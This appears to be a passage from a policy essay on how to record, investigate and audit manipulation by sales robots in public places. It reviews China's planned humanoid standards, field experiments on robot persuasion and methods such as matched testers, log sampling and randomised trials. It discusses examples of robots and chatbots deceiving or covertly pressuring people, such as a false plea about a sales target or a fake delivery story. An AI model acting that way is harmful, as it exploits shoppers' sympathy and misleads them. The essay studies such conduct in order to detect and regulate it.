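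But accountability in Bovens's sense requires that consequences be possible. If a retailer's logs went to an investigator who could only make recommendations, and no authority could use them, the retailer would have explained itself without facing any judgement. A sensible compromise would protect what individual staff tell the investigators, so that they stay candid, but let a consumer authority obtain the machine's own records. The authority needs those records, and the possibility of a fine won't change what the machine logs.

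Winfield and colleagues planned to try out the process in RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project. They designed three staged accidents with real robots: a care robot, an educational toy and an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the people in the accident, the witnesses and the investigators. This is a good way to find out whether ordinary witness statements and a log are enough to reconstruct events. But none of the exercises involves selling, and each starts from an accident that everyone knows has happened. A useful fourth exercise would send volunteers past a robot that pleaded with only some of them, then give one team of investigators the full log and another only the required fields.

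### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

A recorder helps investigators, but a visitor in the walkway has different needs. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades a system separately for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. Grades run from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and the same robot can score well for one group and badly for another.

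For users, level 1 means accessible information with examples of how the system behaves, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask why the system has just done something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 is a continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs to know. For investigators, the recording improves with each level, and at the higher levels it includes the system's decisions and the reasons for them. For bystanders, the basic concern is whether they can tell that they are near an autonomous system and that it may be collecting data about them.

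A shopper who stops to talk to the robot is not clearly a user or a bystander. She will never read a manual or take a training course, so the first two user levels don't help her. Level 3 could help a good deal if she asked why the robot had asked for her email address and it drew on its stored instructions to tell her that the retailer had set a sign-up target. An answer that the model made up on the spot would be much less useful.

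The standard is voluntary and lets whoever applies it choose the level, which makes it most useful in contracts. A retailer or landlord, for example, could refuse any robot below a stated level for investigators without writing its own technical specification.

### China's planned standards for humanoids

In June 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched a national platform that gives each humanoid robot a 29-character code. According to Zhou, the platform had already assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. Under the accompanying standard, the code stays with the robot for life, and every humanoid sold or used in China needs an entry in a product information system. A repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must link the code again and retest the robot. How well these rules address manipulation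 depends largely on whether a new language model counts as a key part, since it can greatly change what the robot says.

The ministry now wants binding rules. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), a notice dated 2 December, invites comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards. The consultation is about whether to start the projects, although news reports have called the ethics standard among them a draft. The ethics standard is not in force, and its detailed requirements could still change a great deal.

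*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes what the ethics standard should contain. Each robot would have a unique, unalterable code and would remind people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on. Makers would have to limit excessive emotional companionship, avoid inducing emotional dependence in users, and provide a one-touch control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. Other rules would cover consent, encryption of biometric data and deletion of stored data within set times.

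The standard would also set out duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Stan (2026) explains in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the identifier is meant to trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. The standard combines the evidence view with the idea that each party should answer for its own part. Tracing would work only if the identifier led to the current operator and software as well as to the factory.

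A separate standard among the nine covers data recording. Its drafters will have to decide whether it covers only movements and faults or also speech and instructions, and how long companies must keep the records. They will also have to reconcile it with the ethics standard's deletion rules. If a shop must delete conversations after a week, a visitor who complains after two weeks will be able to identify the robot but will have no record of what it said.

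The planned limits on emotion suit homes better than shops. A visitor doesn't become dependent on a robot she meets for one minute, so a ban on fostering dependence would not obviously stop the plea about being in trouble. The one-touch control might stop it, but only if the plea counts as part of the emotional mode and people in the walkway are allowed to press the button. Even then, a passer-by may not know the button exists.

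Separate guidelines for robot research and development, issued by China's science ministry on 30 November, address manipulation more directly. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), they call on developers to prevent "emotional manipulation and improper inducement". But this provision applies to robots aimed at vulnerable groups such as children, older people and people with disabilities, while a sales robot in a shopping centre is aimed at everyone.

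Some robots in public places may fall outside the planned standards. In August, a draft MIIT guideline for humanoid standards defined humanoids as AI-driven machines with human-like forms and capabilities that perform complex tasks autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). If the mandatory standards adopt this definition, they would not cover a robot seal, and it is doubtful whether they would cover a robot that a person steers from another city.

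Large manufacturers are helping to write the ethics standard. Stan names UBTech, Unitree and Agibot. They know what a robot can record and what that costs, and a standard written without them could easily demand something impossible. But UBTech has a direct interest in how strictly the standard limits emotional companionship. In June it launched a line of lifelike humanoids that it markets for emotional companionship, with a model that it says recognises more than 20 emotions. It had taken over 13,000 pre-orders by early July, more than ten times its sales of full-size humanoids in all of 2025, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). UBTech designed the most expensive version mainly for commercial use. When the full text of the standard appears, readers might first check whether the fields that would expose a sales target are compulsory, since makers and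 their customers have the least reason to volunteer those.

### Recording the people who walk past

A recorder that can reconstruct every encounter also records everyone who walks past. The draft for the ethical black box allows for sound clips and camera images, so the recorder would store the voice, face and refusal of a shopper who says no to the robot, without her consent. The operator might also use the log for purposes unrelated to incidents, such as studying which shoppers give in.

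A black box could even create the kind of deception that Danaher considers most serious. If it saved an image every ten seconds, regardless of where the robot's head was pointing, it would mislead anyone who took a turned head as a sign that the robot had stopped looking.

The best reply to the privacy objection is that most evidence of manipulation comes from the robot. Investigators need the robot's words, gestures, instructions and model version, but much less from the visitor, perhaps only a code showing that she refused and then agreed. A recorder for sales robots could therefore leave out images and sound by default and keep the text of the robot's speech for months, with any names removed. An operator could also encrypt the log so that only an authority held the key.

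Without images, nobody could tell from the log whether the robot had pleaded mainly with children, which would matter a great deal under the rules on vulnerable consumers. The robot could estimate each visitor's age and record only an age group, which would partly solve the problem, but it would then be analysing the faces of everyone it met. Some loss of evidence seems acceptable here, given how little each visitor stands to lose in an encounter.

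### Incidents that nobody reports

Accident investigation starts when someone reports an accident, such as an aircraft crash or a person found on the floor by a neighbour. Visitors who sign up because a robot seemed to be in trouble go home thinking they did it a small favour, and they have no reason to report it. So even a perfect recorder could run in a public walkway for a year without anyone opening the log.

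Winfield and colleagues count deception, over-trust and violations of privacy or dignity among the harms that social robots can cause, so their framework covers more than injuries. They also note that hospitals and airlines routinely look into minor incidents and near misses. The English health service receives more than two million reports of safety incidents a year, and only about one in forty involves moderate or severe harm or death, so reporting systems can evidently handle large numbers of small events.

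However, those reports come largely from staff who can see that something went wrong and whose employer wants to know. Shop staff may see only that sign-ups are rising. Operators could set triggers that don't depend on anyone feeling wronged, such as a sudden jump in sign-ups or a phrase like "in trouble" in the robot's speech. A few complaints to the number on the robot's chest could also be enough to open the log.

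Such triggers would probably have caught the loyalty scheme within days. They would miss a robot that varied its wording and made its gains slowly, and they would not help if the operator preferred not to look. Those cases require audits, which examine robots without waiting for an incident.

### Who would investigate

In 2020, Winfield and colleagues knew of no country that had a body for investigating social robot accidents comparable to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Robot accidents in English care homes could go to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but the researchers doubted that either had the expertise. The only investigation body they knew to have experience with autonomous vehicles was the US National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated five accidents. They urged regulators to set up branches to investigate robot accidents and, even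 more urgently, to start recording accidents and near misses so that there would at least be statistics.

A national robot investigator like those for aviation would make little sense for manipulation in shops. Investigators can spend months on a plane crash because crashes are rare and terrible, but a robot's single plea for a shopper's email address justifies perhaps an hour. Most safety investigations in airlines and hospitals are quick and internal, and a retailer could investigate its robot's misbehavior the same way. But the retailer profits from the sign-ups, so its findings should be open to outside review.

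Consumer authorities seem better placed to review those inquiries than a new agency, because they already have legal tests for misleading and aggressive selling and can usually demand documents from traders. They mostly lack staff who can read a robot's log. A common log format would help, since a small technical team could then compare the robots in a hundred shops without learning each maker's system. The team could also check whether several operators' robots had used the same plea at the same time, which would suggest that it came from the software supplier.

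## Do robots change what people do in public?

The cost of registers, recorders and investigators would be hard to justify if robots barely affected what people do. Researchers have tested this for almost two decades, in places such as museums, malls and laboratories. Most of their experiments measure compliance (whether people do what the robot asks) rather than manipulation. Someone may hold a door open for a robot out of politeness or curiosity, with her judgement intact. Researchers can learn about manipulation from an experiment only if they compare what people do with and without a feature that might bypass or exploit judgement, such as a false story.

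Human sellers and advertising screens influence people too. The case for special duties is stronger if robots influence people more than either does, but few of the experiments included a human making the same request.

### Donations in a museum

In the summer of 2008, a robot about four feet tall asked visitors to Boston's Museum of Science for money. *Persuasive Robotics*, a master's thesis (Siegel, 2009), describes the whole study, and a paper with the same main title (Siegel, Breazeal and Norton, 2009) reports the findings on the robot's gender. Each of the 340 participants received five one-dollar bills. The robot explained how it worked and then asked for donations to research at the MIT Media Lab, all in a curtained-off space. A hidden operator ran the performance, but the researchers had scripted the robot's words and movements.

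One comparison, with 87 visitors, changed only the robot's recorded voice. Men gave an average of $2.78 to the robot with a female voice and $1.96 to the one with a male voice, while women gave slightly more to the male voice. The differences in amount were not statistically significant, but men were significantly more likely to give something to the female voice. That finding is tentative because the researchers mostly ran the two voices on different days or with long pauses in between, and used one speaker for each. They also looked at many measures and subgroups, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

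In another comparison, with 82 visitors, the researchers opened the curtain behind the robot and told people that the operator there controlled it. Visitors who saw the operator tended to give more, though the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance. Siegel had expected them to give less. Perhaps people find it harder to refuse when someone is watching, as someone usually is in a busy walkway. MIT Media Lab's *Persuasive Robotics*, a summary of the project, reports that people were also more likely to donate if others had seen them shake the robot's hand.

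Nobody in the study encountered a human fundraiser or a donation box without a robot, so the results can't show how much the robot added. The team had also given visitors the money only minutes before asking for it back.

The robot asked openly, so most of the giving counts as compliance. The effect of the voice is harder to classify, because a man who gives more readily to a female voice may not know that it affected him. If an operator tested several voices and picked the one that raised the most money from men, this would come close to manipulation even if everything the robot said was true.

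### A robot at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories where residents need a card to enter. As people approached, it asked, "Would you let me in?" A hidden researcher steered it and chose its replies from a short script. The study covered 108 people in 72 encounters, including a few in which the robot asked to be let out.

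Three of 16 people on their own let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then gave it a transparent box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company, and had it tell people it was making a delivery. This time, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in.

This comparison comes much closer to manipulation than the museum study, because the robot had no delivery to make. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, and the disguise suggested a false purpose. The robot's plea in the loyalty scheme similarly gives people a false reason to do a small favour. However, the researchers changed the robot's words and appearance together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the lie and how much from the cookies.

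The plain robot's success with groups is easier to explain as compliance. Some groups laughed and talked about how cool the robot was, and one woman admitted letting the delivery robot in only to share a video of it. In 15 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, yet people still helped it in 13 of them. Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed somebody else would deal with the danger.

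The study did not test a human intruder for comparison, but the researchers cite a US government report on undercover agents who tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas in 1999 and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and dormitories are very different places, but the agents' success rate gives no reason to think that people open doors more readily for robots than for humans.

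### Coupons in a shopping mall

*Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context* (Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues, 2013) describes two trials in a Japanese mall that are the closest published match to the loyalty scheme. In the first trial, people could choose and print coupons for shops and restaurants on a large screen. On different days, the screen stood alone, next to a robot 30 cm tall on a stand, or next to one 120 cm tall. Fixed rules determined most of the robots' actions, while a person handled speech recognition and decided when a conversation should start.

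| Set-up | Walked past | Used the system | Printed a coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 5,698 | 7 | Not reported |
| Screen and small robot | 6,325 | 95 | 14 |
| Screen and larger robot | 4,300 | 154 | 8 |

The robots were very good at attracting attention. About one person in 800 used the screen when it stood alone, and one in 29 did when the larger robot was there. But most of those who stopped only chatted or asked for directions. People printed about 2.2 coupons per thousand passersby with the small robot and about 1.8 with the larger one. Without a robot, the rate would be 1.2 even if all seven people who used the screen printed a coupon. So the robots probably increased printing, but by much less than they increased attention.

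Of the 161 people who approached a robot themselves, 21 printed a coupon, compared with only one of the 88 whom a robot addressed first. People who wanted a coupon were presumably more likely to walk up to the robot, so this doesn't prove that being approached puts people off. Still, it is mildly reassuring about bystanders, since a robot that calls out to strangers may persuade few of them.

In the second trial, the small robot offered coupons in different ways. When it offered only a recommended coupon, 10 of 118 people printed it. When it showed all the coupons in a category before recommending one, only 1 of 104 printed the recommended coupon, about the same as when it made no recommendation (1 of 138). The recommendation itself therefore seems to have had little effect. It worked mainly when the robot offered nothing else, which limits people's choice more than it persuades them. A robot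 presented as a neutral guide could mislead people by hiding the alternatives, but a printed leaflet could do the same.

Some shoppers evidently used their judgement. Some hesitated over the choice, one party discussed it for more than two minutes, and others decided against a coupon and went to look at the shops themselves.

### Matching the story to the passer-by

A robot called Sam asked passers-by for help and changed its story to suit their cultural background. Sanoubari, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Good Robot Design or Machiavellian?*, report that people helped for significantly longer when the story matched their background. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, put the increase at nearly 30%. The Sam study is unusually relevant to public places because it was done in the field with unsuspecting strangers.

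*A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby* (Sanoubari, 2018), the thesis behind the study, compared a script for Sam that matched the person's culture with one that did not. Some of the gain could therefore come from the mismatched script putting people off. Comparing the matching script with a neutral one would show how much the matching itself added.

Sanoubari and colleagues at first saw the result as a success and later asked whether their robot, Sam, was manipulative. Sam changed its story to get more work out of people, who gained little from the change and could easily have been unaware of it. A human fundraiser who chats about a donor's home town does something similar, and few people would call that manipulation. Sam's behaviour is more troubling because its story changed, and a person who tells each stranger a different story about themselves to win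 sympathy is lying to most of them.

Sam needed very little information to do this. *Responsible Personalisation* distinguishes adaptation, in which a robot responds to the situation or to a broad type of user, from personalisation, in which it models the individual. A shop's robot will mostly adapt, because it has only a minute with each stranger, but it could personalise if it recognised returning customers or had access to their loyalty accounts. Berzuk and colleagues imagine a sales robot that combines facial analysis with a shopper's public social media posts.

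*Responsible Personalisation* argues that a robot's body may amplify the effect of personalisation. People may notice tailored behaviour more when a robot is in front of them, and be more inclined to see it as intentional or caring. The most direct evidence it cites comes from teaching, where learners gained more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from personalised tutoring by voice or on a screen. It is plausible that this carries over to selling, but that is a guess.

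### Following a robot through smoke

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged emergency. A robot controlled by a hidden researcher guided volunteers to a room, sometimes after leading them to the wrong one and circling there. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed the volunteers towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

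The university counted 42 volunteers across the whole project. Booth and colleagues note that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including those it had just led astray. People began to doubt it only in further tests where it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations from the researchers that are milder than blind obedience. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or believed they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The robot also had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The experiment compared robots that had guided people well with robots that had guided them badly, so it can't show whether people would have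 followed a human guide or a lit arrow just as readily.

The result applies better to a station or hospital than to a shop. People there may follow a robot with an official label because they assume that someone has checked it. In these places, a robot that makes mistakes could do more harm than one that manipulates people. A pushy robot in a shop has no such authority, and shoppers have time to think.

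How much people will do for a robot also seems to depend on the request. Booth and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot in a home made odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a flower pot. Participants were less willing to do things they couldn't undo. Joining a loyalty scheme is easy to undo, so people may agree to it without much thought.

### Children and groups of robots

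Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, used a classic test in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. Adults tended to go along with a group of humans but not with a group of small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. They got 87% of the answers right when alone but 75% with the robots present, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

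The robots' influence on the children comes close to manipulation, because the robots gave them no reason to change their answers. A child who can see the right line but names the wrong one is responding to social pressure. This finding supports extra protection for children, which EU consumer law and the AI Act already allow for. However, the children in the laboratory faced several robots that all gave the same answer, while a child in a shopping centre would usually meet only one, often with a parent nearby.

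### Suspicion and play

People don't always trust a robot's friendliness. Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, had a robot or a human offer people either a cookie or a cookie with two dollars. The extra money made people suspect a hidden drawback, and some turned down the robot's gift because they inferred bad intentions. So a robot that tries too hard to please could lose customers. But suspicion protects people only if they notice something odd, such as money offered with a free cookie. A robot that sounds worried about its job may only seem sad and raise no suspicion.

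People sometimes enjoy a robot's deception. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by holding out a cone and pulling it away. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same with a model cone. They recruited 91 people and analysed the results for 90. Each person received the cone once in the ordinary way and once after a series of tricks. The researchers did not warn participants that the study involved deception.

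Participants found the teasing robot more enjoyable and engaging, but also less reliable, less honest about its intentions and less safe. The length of the tricks did not significantly change these ratings. The tricks also did not affect how much people would pay for an ice cream overall, although those who saw the longest version said they would pay more after the tricks than after a plain handover. Participants gave these ratings after a single laboratory session, so nobody knows whether they would still enjoy the tricks after repeated visits.

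The arm deceives people about where the cone is going, but it is hard to call this manipulation. Customers discover the trick within a second, and it isn't meant to influence their decisions. A rule against all deceptive movements by robots would ban this harmless performance, whereas a rule against deceiving people to get their money, data or help would allow it. The distinction would be less clear if a shop used the tricks to keep children near the counter while the robot tried to sell them something.

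### Whether a body adds influence

If a robot's body makes no difference, existing rules for screens and chatbots might be enough. *Responsible Personalisation* cites a review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues, who found that people perceive physical agents more favourably than virtual ones. A body could also improve task performance, especially when the robot acted as the person's superior or subordinate. But people can like a robot, or do better at a task with one, without giving in to it.

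The results on trust are mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* reports one study that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, though people came to trust the robot more over repeated sessions. It reports another that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker, though people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker after a failure. In healthcare, participants followed instructions from a robot more than from a tablet. Another study found that having a body made no difference to how attractive or involving children found an agent, though they enjoyed it more when it also used gestures.

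Sympathy may matter more than trust for a robot that pleads. *Responsible Personalisation* reports that children felt significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for the same robot on a screen. Berzuk and colleagues cite similar evidence that people feel sorrier for a robot in distress than for a virtual character. Participants in these studies did not have to give an email address, but the findings suggest that the plea in the walkway would work less well as a pop-up.

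A robot's body can also limit people's choices directly. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot that can hand something to a person but can't take it back. A shopper who accepted a sample from such a robot would have to keep it or find somewhere to put it down. This dark pattern is in the robot's hardware and would work even on someone who felt no sympathy for the robot or trust in it.

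Having a body seems to help a robot get noticed and liked, and sometimes obeyed. How much it helps a robot sell things in public is still largely unknown. The mall trials suggest that it may help mainly by making people stop, which gives the robot a chance to persuade them.

### Robots that write their own lines

The robots in these field trials used recordings, fixed scripts or lines that a hidden person selected. None composed its own sentences. Berzuk and colleagues, who worry about robots' influence, concede that researchers often stage such experiments to exaggerate the effect, with robots that wouldn't be feasible in practice. The possibility that trials understate the effect now seems at least as important, because we may learn little about a robot that can answer a shopper's objections from one that could only say "please" or repeat its question.

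Experiments show that chatbots can be persuasive without a body. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Unlike the museum study, this one included a human comparison. A robot with similar software asking for donations in a station could well outperform the older scripted robots, although people there can walk away and may be in a hurry.

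However, the donation result alone can't show whether the AI won people over with good reasons or with pressure and guilt.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) compared hidden and open influence in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

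The open conversation had a far larger effect than the covert chatbot, which is good evidence that hidden influence need not be especially powerful. The open conversation was also more honest, so the strength of an effect is a poor test for manipulation. But the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and it was trying to change a political opinion. A robot in a shop can raise its subject with everyone, and it only needs a small favour on the spot. The false delivery story at the dormitory suggests that deception can work well for such requests.

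### What would justify special duties

The evidence doesn't show that people in public places are helpless in front of robots. Most shoppers in the Japanese mall walked past, and most of those who stopped left without a coupon. A general claim that robots overpower adults' judgement would be a weak basis for new law. Narrower duties are easier to justify where the effects look stronger or the people are more exposed. For example, the law could require operators to ensure that a robot gives the true reason for its requests, and to take extra care with robots that meet many children or carry an official label.

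Scale is another reason for special duties, and it applies even if each robot is only slightly persuasive. A roboticist writing in The Conversation argues that the value of persuasive technology lies in its scale, and warns that robots could become tools of mass influence for whoever controls them. Suppose a chain had a hundred robots that each held a hundred conversations a day, and a false plea won one extra sign-up in every hundred conversations. The chain would gain about 36,500 sign-ups a year, but a store manager might not notice the one extra sign-up a day from each robot. A human seller could use the same plea, but it would not spread to every branch overnight, as it could with robots.

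The scale argument supports placing duties on the companies that can see all the robots' results more than it supports requiring a costly recorder in every machine. It also depends on a number that nobody has measured. In a useful experiment, a robot with a language model would ask visitors to a real shopping centre to join a scheme, using a plain request with some and the false plea with others. A human employee and a screen would make the same two requests. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone who joined the real reason for the request and offer to cancel their sign-up. Sign-ups would measure compliance, and if many more people cancelled after the plea than after the plain request, that would be a reasonable sign of manipulation.

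## Could an auditor detect manipulation by a robot?

A retailer could run an experiment to find out whether a robot's false plea raised sign-ups. An outside auditor can walk up to the robot and listen, but she can't see its instructions, the sales figures or what it told the previous visitor. Since few visitors will complain, small manipulations may go unnoticed unless someone can detect them by listening to the robot or has the power to demand more information.

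### What an auditor would look for

Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023), in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, used research on dark patterns and social robots to suggest how such patterns could appear in robots. Their main concern is that people, especially children and older people, may form a one-sided emotional bond with a robot that reads their emotions and responds with simulated ones. Their catalogue of patterns therefore suits elder care and teaching better than shopping centres.

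Many dark patterns, however, do not require a bond with the user. In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues published a widely used scheme that sorts dark patterns in websites and apps into five strategies, all of which a robot in a shop could use.

| Strategy | What the robot might do | What a tester could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Ask again each time a visitor says no | The repeated requests, if she keeps refusing |
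| Obstruction | Take an email address in seconds but send people to a service desk to withdraw it | The extra effort, if she tries to withdraw |
| Sneaking | Add consent to marketing when someone asks for a map | The extra consent, if she reads the whole screen |
| Interface interference | Display a large green "yes", or lower its head after a refusal | The display and the gesture, but not why a designer chose them |
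| Forced action | Give directions only to people who type in an email address | The condition, as soon as she asks the way |

An auditor could check the robot's speech for four tactics that Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek (2024) distinguish in *Computers as Bad Social Actors*, a study of interfaces that act socially. The tactics are playing on emotions, being pushy, mothering users and being passive-aggressive. The plea about being in trouble plays on emotions. A robot that answered a refusal with "Fine, I'll just stand here by myself" would be passive-aggressive. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly examines which known dark patterns could carry over to chatbots.

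An auditor can use these catalogues to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how common any of it is. A match also doesn't prove manipulation, because a robot that asks twice may have misheard the first answer.

### Four marks of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses how an AI system could manipulate people without its designers intending it. The paper identifies four features in earlier definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four are hard to measure, and an outsider can observe some much more easily than others.

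A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. The auditor checks whether any path from the system's action to its reward runs through a person's state of mind. If a company retrained the shop robot on its sign-up figures, a path would run from the robot's sentence to the visitor's pity, then to her sign-up and the reward. The loyalty scheme has no such path because the target appears only in the model's written instructions. But an integrator that tried several sets of instructions and kept the one that produced the most sign-ups would create similar pressure. An outsider can't see any of this from the walkway, and an incentive doesn't prove that the system acts on it.

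Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and doesn't excuse its designers. The concept helps to distinguish a plea the robot made once by chance from one it makes whenever the plea is useful. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. An auditor with access to the robot could run a simpler test by replacing its sign-up target with the task of giving directions. If the pleas stopped, that would be good evidence that they served the target.

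Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be covert, while Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as a matter of degree. An auditor could ask visitors as they leave whether they noticed the influence, but visitors may misunderstand how the robot works, and a question such as "Did the robot pressure you?" encourages them to say yes. Berzuk and colleagues add that people may not expect social manipulation from a machine or have any experience of dealing with it. Awareness is also a poor measure of whether the influence worked, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them.

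To judge harm, an auditor has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is easier when a shopper has given away an email address than when a news feed has shifted someone's political views over several years. Somebody must still decide whether giving away the address counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues see some promise in asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change. Offering shoppers a chance to cancel their sign-up is in effect a way of asking them.

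False statements are the easiest form of manipulation to catch, because EU consumer law doesn't require proof of intent. If a shop's robot pleads with customers to buy something so that it won't suffer for missing its sales target, an auditor could nearly settle the matter with a recording of the plea and a letter asking the retailer whether anything happens to a robot that misses its target. Manipulation is hardest to detect when every sentence is true and the effect depends on who hears which sentence, and when.

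### Undercover visits by matched testers

In an undercover visit, a tester poses as a shopper and follows a script. She might ask for directions, refuse the loyalty scheme twice and walk away. Matched testers follow the same script but differ in one respect, such as age or whether they have a child with them. If the robot is consistently more persistent with one of them, the operator needs to explain why. Researchers have long used paired testers to detect discrimination by landlords.

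*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for online services. The auditor goes through a process from beginning to end, records how the interface responds, and compares the record with a fixed list of dark patterns. Screenshots alone can miss patterns that emerge only through interaction, and a photograph of a robot could miss them too. The paper examines whether a language model can do the auditing. A language model connected by text to the robot's model could hold thousands of conversations overnight, but it would not see a robot's drooping head or hear its childlike voice.

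Carroll and colleagues consider access and legal risk serious obstacles to testing a deployed system with simulated users, because owners have little reason to allow it and user agreements typically forbid it. A robot in a public place is easier to test because anyone can walk up to it without accepting any terms. But a shopping centre can still ask testers to leave, and in some countries secret recording could be illegal if a person turns out to be speaking through the robot remotely.

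How many visits an auditor needs depends on how often the robot misbehaves. If it pleads after half of all refusals, five visits with one refusal each have a 97% chance of catching it. If it pleads after one refusal in fifty, twenty such visits have only about a one-in-three chance, and the auditor needs about 150 to reach 95%.

Testers are unlikely to be able to tell from the robot's manner that it is lying. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues note in *RoboLeaks* that human liars give off some involuntary signals, which nobody had yet built into robots. They propose building them in to make robots' deception more transparent. These signals are weak even in humans, and one broad analysis found only a higher voice and wider pupils particularly reliable. In games against deceptive robots, people may not be able to tell honesty from deception, especially early on. A tester therefore has to check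 the robot's statements against the facts, for example by asking staff how many pans are left.

Undercover visits provide evidence of how the robot behaves, but not of whether its plea works on shoppers. The testers know why they are there and refuse because the script requires it.

### Inspecting goals, prompts and update history

An inspector who obtains the robot's instructions might need only one line of them to detect manipulation, such as an order to tell people that the robot will be scrapped. Sales targets and contracts that pay the integrator for each sign-up reveal commercial incentives. An email reporting that the robot's drooping head raised sign-ups would show why the maker kept it. The update history can link a change in the robot's behaviour to a date and a company.

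Several companies hold these records, so an inspector who could question only the retailer would get the sales target but perhaps not the instructions or the model version.

The instructions did not include the plea in the loyalty scheme, so even the full set of records would not explain it. Nobody can tell from a prompt alone everything a language model will say. The inspector would have to run the same model with the same instructions, refuse many times and record the replies, which is possible only if the supplier has kept the old version. Carroll and colleagues hope that tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually help identify its incentives, but in 2023 they still considered this speculative for language models.

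### Sampling interaction logs

If the robot records its speech, for example with an ethical black box, an auditor can read what it said to real visitors. She should choose the sample herself, so that the operator can't pick the politest conversations. She should focus on conversations in which the visitor refused to sign up, since the robot is unlikely to plead with people who agree. If it pleads in one of every fifty refusals, reading 150 randomly chosen refusals gives her a 95% chance of finding a plea. That is the same chance as making 150 visits would give her, and it costs much less.

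A robot's logs can reveal patterns across visitors that no single tester would notice, such as the robot recommending an expensive pan mainly to people who hesitate. But the logs may omit some of the robot's behavior, such as its gestures, and they don't show what visitors believed.

They are also a poor guide to whether a tactic works. Suppose 100 people meet the robot. Twenty join at once and 80 refuse. The robot pleads with all 80, and eight of them change their minds. The plea may have won as many as eight extra sign-ups. But only 10% of the people who heard it joined, compared with 100% of those who didn't, so a careless auditor might conclude that pleading puts people off. The comparison is misleading because the robot pleads only with people who have already refused.

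### Switching the cue off for some visitors

In a randomised trial, the operator switches off the suspect cue, such as a plea or a lowered head, for a randomly chosen half of visitors and changes nothing else. If sign-ups are clearly higher among visitors who get the cue, the cue is very probably the reason.

The smaller the effect, the more visitors the trial needs. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if the cue does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If p₁ is the sign-up rate without the cue and p₂ the rate with it, the number of visitors needed in each group is roughly:

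n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the standard values for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. If the plea raises sign-ups from 10% to 20%, the sum in brackets is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Dividing this by 0.1² and multiplying by 7.85 gives 196, so the trial needs about 200 visitors in each group. If the plea raises sign-ups only to 15%, the formula gives 683 and a slightly more exact version gives 686, so about 690 per group is a sensible target.

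The next table shows how long these trials would take if each robot held 100 conversations in a ten-hour day. The last row uses the effect from the earlier example of a chain with a hundred robots, where a false plea produced one extra sign-up per hundred conversations.

| Sign-up rate without and with the cue | Visitors per group | Time with one robot | Time with a hundred robots |
|---|---|---|---|
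| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 4 days | Less than an hour |
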